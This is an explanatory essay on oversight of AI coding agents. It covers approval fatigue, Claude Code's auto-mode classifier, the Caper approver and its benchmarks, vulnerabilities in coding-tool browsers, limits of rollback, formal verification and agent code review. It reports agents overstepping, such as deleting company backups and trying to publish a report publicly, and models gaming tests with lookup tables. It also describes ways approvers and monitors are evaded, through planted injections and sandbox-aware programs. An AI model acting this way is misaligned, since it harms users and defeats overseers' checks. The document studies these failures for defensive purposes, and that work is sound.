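An approval request limits harm only if the user pays attention to it. People who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of requests. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

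Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without thinking. That isn't very strong evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if one in 500 were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative. People evidently object when they have something substantial to read, although a plan is also easier to dislike than a single command.

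Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured how much attention people pay to approval requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them its purpose. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

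An illustration shows what these rates could mean over a year. Suppose a developer gets 200 requests a week and one in 500 is harmful:

200 × 52 ÷ 500 ≈ 21 harmful requests a year

A reviewer who catches 70% of them lets about 6 through. With the rates from the experiment, the results are much worse:

| Who decides | Share caught | Harmful requests let through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer in the illustration | 70% | 6 |
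| The testers on average | 13.6% | 18 |
| The testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | 20 |
| Claude Code's automatic check, on the same commands | 89% | 2 |

The one-in-500 rate is invented, and the testers may not be typical. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer reviewing a command for the company's live database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing human approval with its automatic check. Even so, a reviewer would have to be about five times as attentive as these testers to reach 70%.

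Adding a person behind the automatic check would have helped very little here, because the testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

One remedy is to request approval less often. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced requests by 84%, because commands inside the boundary no longer need approval. That figure comes from its own staff, and other companies' projects may need the network more. In the illustration, 200 weekly requests would fall to 32. If these still included all 21 harmful requests made over a year, one request in 80 would be harmful, and a developer might read each one more carefully. But harmful commands that stay inside the sandbox would run without any request, so the danger wouldn't necessarily fall as much as the number of requests.

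Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also observed that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more. They watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This may be a sensible use of attention, but it won't stop a deletion that takes only a second.

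### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second model to decide whether to allow an action. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so they can't influence the decision, and it removes the contents of files and web pages so an injection in them can't reach the check directly. A quick first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reasons about those cases. Edits to files inside the project skip the check because version control can undo them.

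In the tests Anthropic published with the design, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent overstepped. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Vague requests can therefore mislead the check as well as the agent. For instance, the check might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

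Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned off approvals, but possibly worse for people who read every command carefully. The experiment suggests that few people may read that carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### One approval for a whole project

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, coding tools also prompt them to decide whether to trust the whole folder. If they agree, the tool can typically load the project's settings and run its code. Research from October 2026 shows how much can depend on this decision.

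Forever Security examined the browsers built into Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's code editor VS Code. These browsers let an agent preview a page it is building and read what the page displays. A normal browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let a page run commands or a local file read other files, and it alone controls the address bar. Help Net Security reports that each of the five tools broke one of these rules. A page could get Cursor's agent to run a command, and a page in Copilot could show a false address above a fake login form. In the other three, a developer who clicked one link in a malicious project could expose keys and passwords from anywhere on the disk. GitHub fixed Copilot on 13 October, but Codex and VS Code had no fix as of 29 October.

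Anthropic and Microsoft both declined Forever's reports and pointed to the trust prompt. On this view, the prompt is the security boundary, and someone who accepts a hostile project has let the attacker in. This view has some merit, because a trusted project can usually run code through its tests and build scripts anyway, so a flaw in the browser may give the attacker little new. Anthropic has also fixed three flaws that let a project's code run before the prompt appeared, as one would expect if it takes the boundary seriously. But its position on the browser isn't entirely consistent, because it declined the report that Forever filed on 23 July and accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day.

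Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, argues that the boundary is fictional. He says that an AI tool is unusable in a project the developer doesn't trust, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the prompt gives no protection. He gives no figures, and "everyone" is surely too strong, since some developers will reject a project that looks suspicious. But the prompt appears before developers have had much chance to read the project, and they can't start work unless they accept. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, trust in a folder also extends to every later change by any contributor. Three vendors closed Mindgard's reports about this in February 2026.

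### When the command doesn't reveal its effect

Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell what a command will do. The command "make clean" runs whatever the project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, lists under "clean". In most projects, that deletes temporary files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects where an agent proposes the same command. In one it deletes the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history.

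Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper that judges a command by its consequences. It works in five steps:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the proposed command there and records what the command does, but holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short effects report, which lists files changed, secrets read, attempted connections and output. The median report is about 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record.
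4. A separate model reads the report with the user's request and the conversation so far, and decides whether the effects fall within the task.
5. If it allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

In one test, the user asked for a database migration, a change to how the data is organised. The project's migration command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part.

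### How Caper compared with other approvers

Wu and colleagues used two test sets. SABER has 682 tasks in which a development job can go wrong through planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes, or a request that is dangerous in that project. YoloFS-Ext, which they extended from an earlier set, has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver should not block it.

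| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

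YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets the agent undo them, but it never blocks anything. The other five existing systems judge text. Qwen3Guard's perfect score on the twins means little, because it blocked no commands on that test set. TS-Guard did worse than no approver, possibly because it blocked 39% of all commands, including some that the agent might have used to inspect the tool first.

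The most convincing result comes from varying the information given to Caper's own approver. Without the effects report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observed effects reduced that share to 1.0%. A cautious approver can prevent a lot of harm by blocking anything unclear, but developers would probably switch it off.

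YoloFS-Ext suits Caper especially well because every hidden harm changes a file and the report lists changed files. Caper's advantage is smaller on SABER, and it disappears for tasks that risk destroying data, where 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. The team revised SABER's scoring after finding false alarms, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring, at 9.0%. Auto mode used the same OpenAI model as Caper for its classifier, which makes the test fair to both methods but doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. Each system attempted each task only once.

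Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without an approver to 48.6%, mostly because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. The delay is modest, at around three seconds for the model's decision plus half a second for an allowed command or a second and a half for a blocked one.

### What Caper has to trust

These results depend on a trustworthy approver, a working rollback and an intact container. These conditions matter more for Caper than for a text-based approver, which can block a command before it runs, because Caper runs every command before judging it. A program that breaks out of the container will therefore have done its damage before the approver sees a report.

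The approver is a language model that reads some text from the project. Wu and colleagues tell it to treat the effects report as evidence and ignore any instructions inside, but an attacker could still plant text to manipulate it, as with any other model. The results also depend on the approver's capability. When the team substituted a weaker model, the effects report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model apparently had the evidence but failed to detect the problem.

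An attacker could also write a program that behaves well when it detects a sandbox, or that waits a week before doing harm. Several commands that each look harmless could together make a harmful change. Neither test set includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, and the injection filters failed under adaptive attack, which is a reason not to assume Caper would withstand one.

Caper runs with the network off because its rollback restores only the container's files. Many programming jobs need the network, if only to download a library. Wu and colleagues argue that a deployment could allow approved addresses, such as package libraries, because the system can roll back whatever arrives. It can, but a request to an approved address can also send data out, as happened with Cowork's files.

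### What no rollback can undo

If an agent deletes a table of users, a backup can restore it, except for any accounts created since the last copy. The backup has to be somewhere the agent can't reach, since the agent at PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's backups along with its database.

Restoring files doesn't bring back information that has left the company. If the agent sends out the mail server's password, the company can change it to make the stolen copy useless, but an attacker may already have read some emails. If a customer list leaks, the company can't make the stolen copy useless by changing the list. In one internal incident that Anthropic says auto mode prevented, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to a company drive failed. If the report had been published, someone could have deleted the page a minute later but wouldn't have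 known who had already copied it.

Sent messages can't be undone either. An agent that tests two-factor login on the real user table could text a code to every customer, and the company could only apologise afterwards. The same goes for a payment, or for a faulty package that other people have already installed. Restoring the service ends an outage, but it doesn't undo the time customers were locked out.

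Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which lets the agent undo its changes afterwards. On SABER, slightly more tasks ended in harm with YoloFS than with no approver. The researchers attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent, which undoing could not retrieve. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the explanation holds for any system that relies on undoing changes.

It therefore makes sense to reserve approval requests for actions that affect outside systems and let the agent edit files freely in a project with a good version history. Auto mode already partly follows this approach. It allows project edits and, by default, never approves sending secrets or code to outsiders. For trial runs, Wu and colleagues suggest routing outgoing traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder replies. The approver would then see the text message before any customer did, but the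 trial would not show the agent whether the real phone network would have delivered it.

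## What evidence can stand in for an explanation?

Sandboxes and approval requests limit the damage an agent can do while it works, but they don't show whether the login system it builds is secure. A developer could test the system's security without learning why the agent wrote the code that way. On this view, a company doesn't need an explanation once it has confirmed that the system rejects wrong passwords, expired codes and forged sessions.

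Programmers already treat compilers this way. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and almost nobody reads the result. But a compiler works from a precise definition of what its output must do, while the login agent started from ten words. Whether a check can replace an explanation depends on what the check compares the code with, and the usual checks compare it with different things:

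| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code gave the expected results on the inputs tried | Other inputs, and mistakes in the expected results |
| Static analysis | A tool found none of the faults it looks for | Rules particular to this company |
| Formal proof | The code meets its specification on every input | Anything the specification omits or gets wrong |
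| Review by a second model | Another model raised no objection | Errors that both models make |
| Review by a person | Somebody accepted the change | Whatever that person didn't read or understand |

### Tests can repeat the author's mistake

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For the login system, tests might try a correct code, a wrong code and a code that someone has already used, but they can't try every possible input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security flaw that went undiscovered for 25 years in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on Unix systems.

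Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover lines that no test reaches. It would probably catch the secret key "mysecret" in the 2025 review's sample login code. Navneet and Chandra describe a tool that compares the modules, functions and parameters in generated code with a list of real ones, which would expose an invented library. However, such a tool has no information about the company's requirement that sessions end after 30 minutes.

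A test can check a company's own rule if whoever writes the test understands the rule. In an example from Columbia DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), a shop takes 10% off orders over $40, but the agent takes 10% off individual items over $40. Three possible orders show the difference:

| Order | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| One item at $60 | $54 | $54 |
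| Two items at $25 each | $45 | $50 |
| One item at $30 and one at $50 | $72 | $75 |

If the same agent writes the tests, they will probably check for $50 and $75, and its code will pass. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of rules. If it writes the tests from the same misreading, close to 10% of rules will have wrong code that passes. If someone else writes the tests and independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time, the figure is about 1%.

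A model that can see the tests may write code that passes them without solving the problem, as the small Gemma models did with lookup tables. Bursuc and colleagues withheld unit tests from their models for this reason. Navneet and Chandra suggest using one model to write code and another to validate it. That helps when the two models make different mistakes, but both may misread a vague request in the same way.

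Tests that the agent writes are still useful. They catch slips such as a reversed condition, and they show when a later change breaks something that used to work. They are much better evidence of what the user wants if a person writes the expected results before the agent starts and the agent can't edit those results.

### Failures that look like success

Many tests also assume that everything around the code works. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The lab describes poor error handling and misunderstood business rules as the most serious and common problems. With either problem, the application often appears to run normally.

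In one of the lab's examples, a journal application has a button meant to summarize the day's entry. The agent used a placeholder instead of asking for a real access key, so the request to the AI service fails. The user sees a default sentence, "Today was a good day…", and may well mistake it for the summary.

The login system could fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent writes code that catches any error from the audit log and lets the sign-in continue. When the disk fills up, customers can still sign in, but the log stops recording them. A test with an empty disk would pass, so someone has to fill the disk on purpose to find the problem.

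The lab's posts don't give the number of failures in each pattern, and its tests used tools from November 2025. The results show that such failures occurred in several popular tools, but not how often they occur now.

### What a proof establishes

Formal verification covers inputs that tests miss. A person typically writes a specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code meets it in every case.

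One task from Bursuc and colleagues is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of 0s and 1s. If valid(v) means that a list contains only 0s and 1s, and int(v) is the number it represents, the specification is:

valid(v₁) ∧ valid(v₂) ⇒ valid(add(v₁, v₂)) ∧ int(add(v₁, v₂)) = int(v₁) + int(v₂)

If both inputs are valid, the output must be valid and represent their sum. The model has to write the function "add" and prove that this holds for lists of any length.

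The paper calls this kind of work "vericoding", in contrast to vibe coding. Its benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Nine models from 2025 had to fill in the missing code and proof for the specifications they were given. After each failed attempt, the model received the proof checker's error messages and tried again, for up to five attempts on most tasks. The researchers' software rejected solutions that used known tricks, such as a command that turns the proof checker off.

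| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The paper's abstract gives only the last column, rounded, so its 82% doesn't describe what any one model could do.

Newer agents do much better on short problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, which has 161 short programming problems in Lean. Each agent had to write the specification, the code and the proofs. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems fully solved one problem. The newer agents solved 75.2% to 96.2% of the problems, excluding those with faulty premises.

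Real software is harder to verify because its parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 multi-module projects with an average of 63 specifications each. The agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5, at a high effort setting, finished 27 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 2.

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left. The grader rejected its work on 14% of the remaining specifications as cheating. All three models now have successors, which may well finish more of the projects.

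Results for Verus call for similar caution. The best agent in an earlier study solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from real projects, but *SeVerus* (2026) points out that these tasks don't fully capture real development, where the supporting parts of a proof may not exist yet.

### The specification can be wrong

A proof establishes that the code does what the specification requires. The developer then has to check the specification, rather than the code, against what the user wanted.

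The CLEVER audit suggests that this is a serious problem even for experts. Sosso and colleagues found arguably wrong specifications for 80 of the 161 problems, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. People had written the specifications as reference answers for functions that take only a few lines to describe. Some were too loose, for example because they didn't say what the function should do with unusual inputs. An earlier automated check had flagged only 18 problems. In 13 further cases, the English description had more than one valid reading.

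Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in nearly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but established something other than what the benchmark's makers intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which retests part of this benchmark with newer models, leaves out six of the benchmark's Lean collections because of their specifications.

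A first specification for the login system might be:

session(u) ⇒ password(u) ∧ code(u)

This means a user *u* can have a session only after giving the right password and the right code. A program that refuses everybody satisfies this condition. Adding the reverse condition, that anyone who gives both gets a session, rules out that program. But the specification still allows a code to work twice, a session to last forever and the audit log to stay empty.

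Software can catch some bad specifications. In *Vero*, an agent can submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, and such proofs exposed several errors while the researchers were building the benchmark. This check wouldn't help with the first login specification, because a program can satisfy that one by refusing everybody. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show a specification is correct or complete.

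Agents can also take advantage of what a specification leaves out. In five cases, an agent replaced a project's algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The researchers treat this as legitimate because the new code met every specification, but a login page that takes 40 seconds to load would also meet a specification that doesn't mention time.

Formal proof seems most useful for a small, central part of the login system, such as the function that creates sessions. Proving the whole system correct would be much harder, partly because codes expire and two requests can present the same code at the same time. *Vero* largely leaves out software whose correctness depends on timing or simultaneous events, so its results provide little evidence of how well agents would handle these problems.

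### The case for ending human review

Most teams don't write formal specifications. They rely on somebody reading the code, and Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that this somebody should usually be another agent. His argument is roughly this:

1. Code review exists to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of what is changing.
2. Agents can do all of this faster and more cheaply. They can read the whole project, run its tests, propose fixes and write explanations on demand.
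3. It doesn't work to have agents write code and people review it. People approve code that looks right, and they can't keep up with the volume.
4. Review takes 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, while the number of defects that only a person would catch is shrinking.

He concludes that an independent agent should review each change. A person would step in when the agent is uncertain or the change is risky.

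The proposal is milder than the title, because Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. A login system would presumably count as high-risk. Monperrus also expects developers to spend more time stating requirements precisely, which fits what the CLEVER audit found.

The point about volume is strong, and He and colleagues' figures on reviewers' workload support it. The claim that people in particular approve agents' code with little scrutiny has less support. Monperrus backs it with a 2015 paper about Microsoft, which predates coding agents. He and colleagues found no sign that AI-written requests got less scrutiny than others at the same company.

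His evidence for the second step is also indirect. It includes benchmarks in which agents fix bugs already reported, but a reviewer has to notice unreported bugs. He also calls agents' reviews "deterministic", although a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

Monperrus raises several objections himself. A model may silently approve a change it doesn't understand. Models from the same family may share blind spots, so one may miss the kind of flaw that another tends to write. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewer in a pull request, and he says this problem has no full solution.

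One of his remedies is to require several models to agree. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and the three models on Li and colleagues' jury all made the same mistake about a buffer overflow.

### How developers respond to agents' comments

In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how useful agents are as reviewers. They collected 54,713 review comments from three agents in 341 Python projects on GitHub and counted how many somebody had marked as resolved.

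| Agent | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

These rates don't measure accuracy, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved after fixing the code or just to clear it from the page. The ranking of the agents is also uncertain, because they comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot often suggested changes to documentation, which may be easier to accept. The paper gives contradictory dates for its data, so it isn't clear which versions of the agents it covers.

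The replies to unresolved comments are more informative. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had a reply, and the researchers read 470 of these discussions. In 112 cases, the developers said the code was deliberate, usually because of something about the project that the agent couldn't see. In 67 cases, the agent was wrong. In another 114, the developers had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved, so the resolution rates may be slightly too low.

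The study supports part of Monperrus's argument, since agents evidently write many comments that developers find worth acting on. It also shows that somebody who knows the project often has to judge those comments. But it can't settle whether agents could replace human reviewers, because that depends on the flaws agents miss, and a missed flaw leaves no comment to study.

Among the silent failures that Columbia DAPLab found, a reviewing agent has a good chance of noticing code that hides errors from the user, because the pattern is visible in the code. It can notice a wrong discount only if it knows the discount rule, and it might misread an ambiguous rule the same way the coding agent did. Columbia DAPLab argues that coding tools treat requirements as preferences, and proposes that the software around the agent extract the rules and enforce them strictly. This could work well for clearly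 stated rules.

A human reviewer may know the unwritten rules. But Oertel and colleagues' experiment showed that people aren't especially reliable at finding errors in unfamiliar code. A reviewer with little time per change probably does more good by checking the expected results in the tests, and what happens when something fails, than by reading every line.

### SAFE-AI: a list of safeguards

A company also needs some way to decide which changes deserve which checks. In August 2025, Navneet and Chandra proposed the SAFE-AI framework, whose name stands for safety, auditability, feedback and explainability. It sorts what an AI tool does into four classes:

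| Class | Example | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive | Proposes the next line of code | Lower, and easy to reverse | Minimal |
| Generative | Writes new code, tests or data | Moderate | Moderate |
| Autonomous | Edits files or deploys changes by itself | High | Human approval, a sandbox and stricter checks |
| Destructive | Deletes a database | Highest, often irreversible | Maximum, with fail-safes |

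Matching oversight to risk is sensible, but the classes overlap. The first three describe how independently the tool acts, while the fourth describes the result of its actions. An agent that deletes a database by itself belongs in both of the last two classes. It may also be impossible to tell in advance whether a command such as "make clean" is destructive.

The framework's safety measures include sandboxes, minimal permissions and checks while the code runs. It calls for logs that nobody can alter for auditability, and relies on developers' ratings of the output for feedback. Its explainability tools include SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Such a tool might show that the word "secure" influenced the login code, but not whether the code is secure.

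The paper's experiments test models, not the SAFE-AI framework. Navneet and Chandra used six small, compressed models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a collection of more than 30,000 synthetic prompts. In one part, each model acted as an agent on a simulated database. The models failed in 25.0% to 34.0% of cases and kept to their constraints in 85.0% to 87.6%. No experiment compared results with and without SAFE-AI, so the paper gives no evidence that the framework reduces harm.

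The results for the models themselves are also hard to interpret. The paper reports "deception" rates of 17.8% to 22.6%. The simulated agents had five kinds of action available, including fabricating test results, so a model that picked at random would have fabricated results 20% of the time. The paper defines deception too loosely to show whether random choice explains the rates, but it seems at least as likely that the small models chose badly as that they tried to deceive.

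The code-generation test restarted whenever a model produced one of several risky commands, so it removed some insecure code before counting the flaws. Many of the paper's citations are also wrong; for instance, its account of the Replit deletion cites a study of user personas. SAFE-AI is a reasonable checklist of safeguards, but most of them need support from other research.

### What the EU AI Act requires

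Navneet and Chandra present SAFE-AI partly as preparation for laws such as the EU AI Act. The Act's duties to keep records and allow human oversight apply to AI systems with high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Writing software doesn't by itself make a coding tool high-risk. The Act separately requires makers of general-purpose models to disclose information about their training data and comply with EU copyright law.

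Three examples show where the line falls:

- An agent writes the login system. The result is conventional software, so the high-risk duties apply neither to it nor to the agent that wrote it.
- An agent writes an AI program that ranks job applicants. That program is likely to be high-risk, and the company that provides it must make sure it keeps logs and that people can oversee it. These logs record how the program runs, which is different from the trace of the session in which the agent wrote it.
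- A company uses the agent itself to control part of a power grid. The agent may then be part of a high-risk system, because of that use.

The Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, for instance when a high-risk system helped to reject their job application. It doesn't give a developer a right to know why an agent turned off certificate checks.

A company is still responsible for its software even when it has no specific duty. Navneet and Chandra cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. They also list NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but it is voluntary and covers AI in general, so a company would have to adapt it to coding agents.

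### An assurance case for the login system

An assurance case is meant to show whether a particular login system is safe to use, which neither a checklist nor a legal category does. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

For the login system, the main claim might be: "This version is secure enough for our customers to sign in to their accounts with a password and a code." The case could continue like this:

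| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets a session without the right password and an unused code | A proof about the function that creates sessions, plus tests whose expected results a person wrote | Every way of signing in uses that function |
| The audit log records every attempt | Tests that fill the disk and disconnect the database | Real failures resemble the ones in the tests |
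| Connections and secret keys are protected | Static analysis, and an attempt to connect with a false certificate | The live system has the same settings as the test copy |
| The agent changed nothing else | The diff, the log of tool calls, and an account with limited permissions | The log is complete |
| The team can repair the system | A practice outage in which the on-call engineer has to restore sign-in | That engineer, or someone with the same knowledge, is available |

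The agent's own explanation doesn't appear as evidence, but it could still help somebody build the case. For example, if the agent mentions that it chose authenticator apps over text messages, a reviewer knows to ask what happens when a customer loses their phone.

The first assumption is the most likely to fail. The developer's request didn't mention lost phones, and an agent might reasonably add a link that lets a customer sign in by email. If that link creates a session through separate code, the proof about the original function is still valid, the tests still pass, and static analysis may find nothing wrong. A second model could easily approve the link, since many websites have one.

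Anyone who can read a customer's email can now get into the account without a password or a code. The main claim is false, although all the evidence in the first row is accurate. Repeating the same checks more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem.

A reviewer could find it by listing every place in the code that creates a session and checking which factors each one requires. An agent can produce that list, and a simple search can check it. The developer would then have to decide how customers who lose their phones should get back in, and add that decision and its own tests to the specification.
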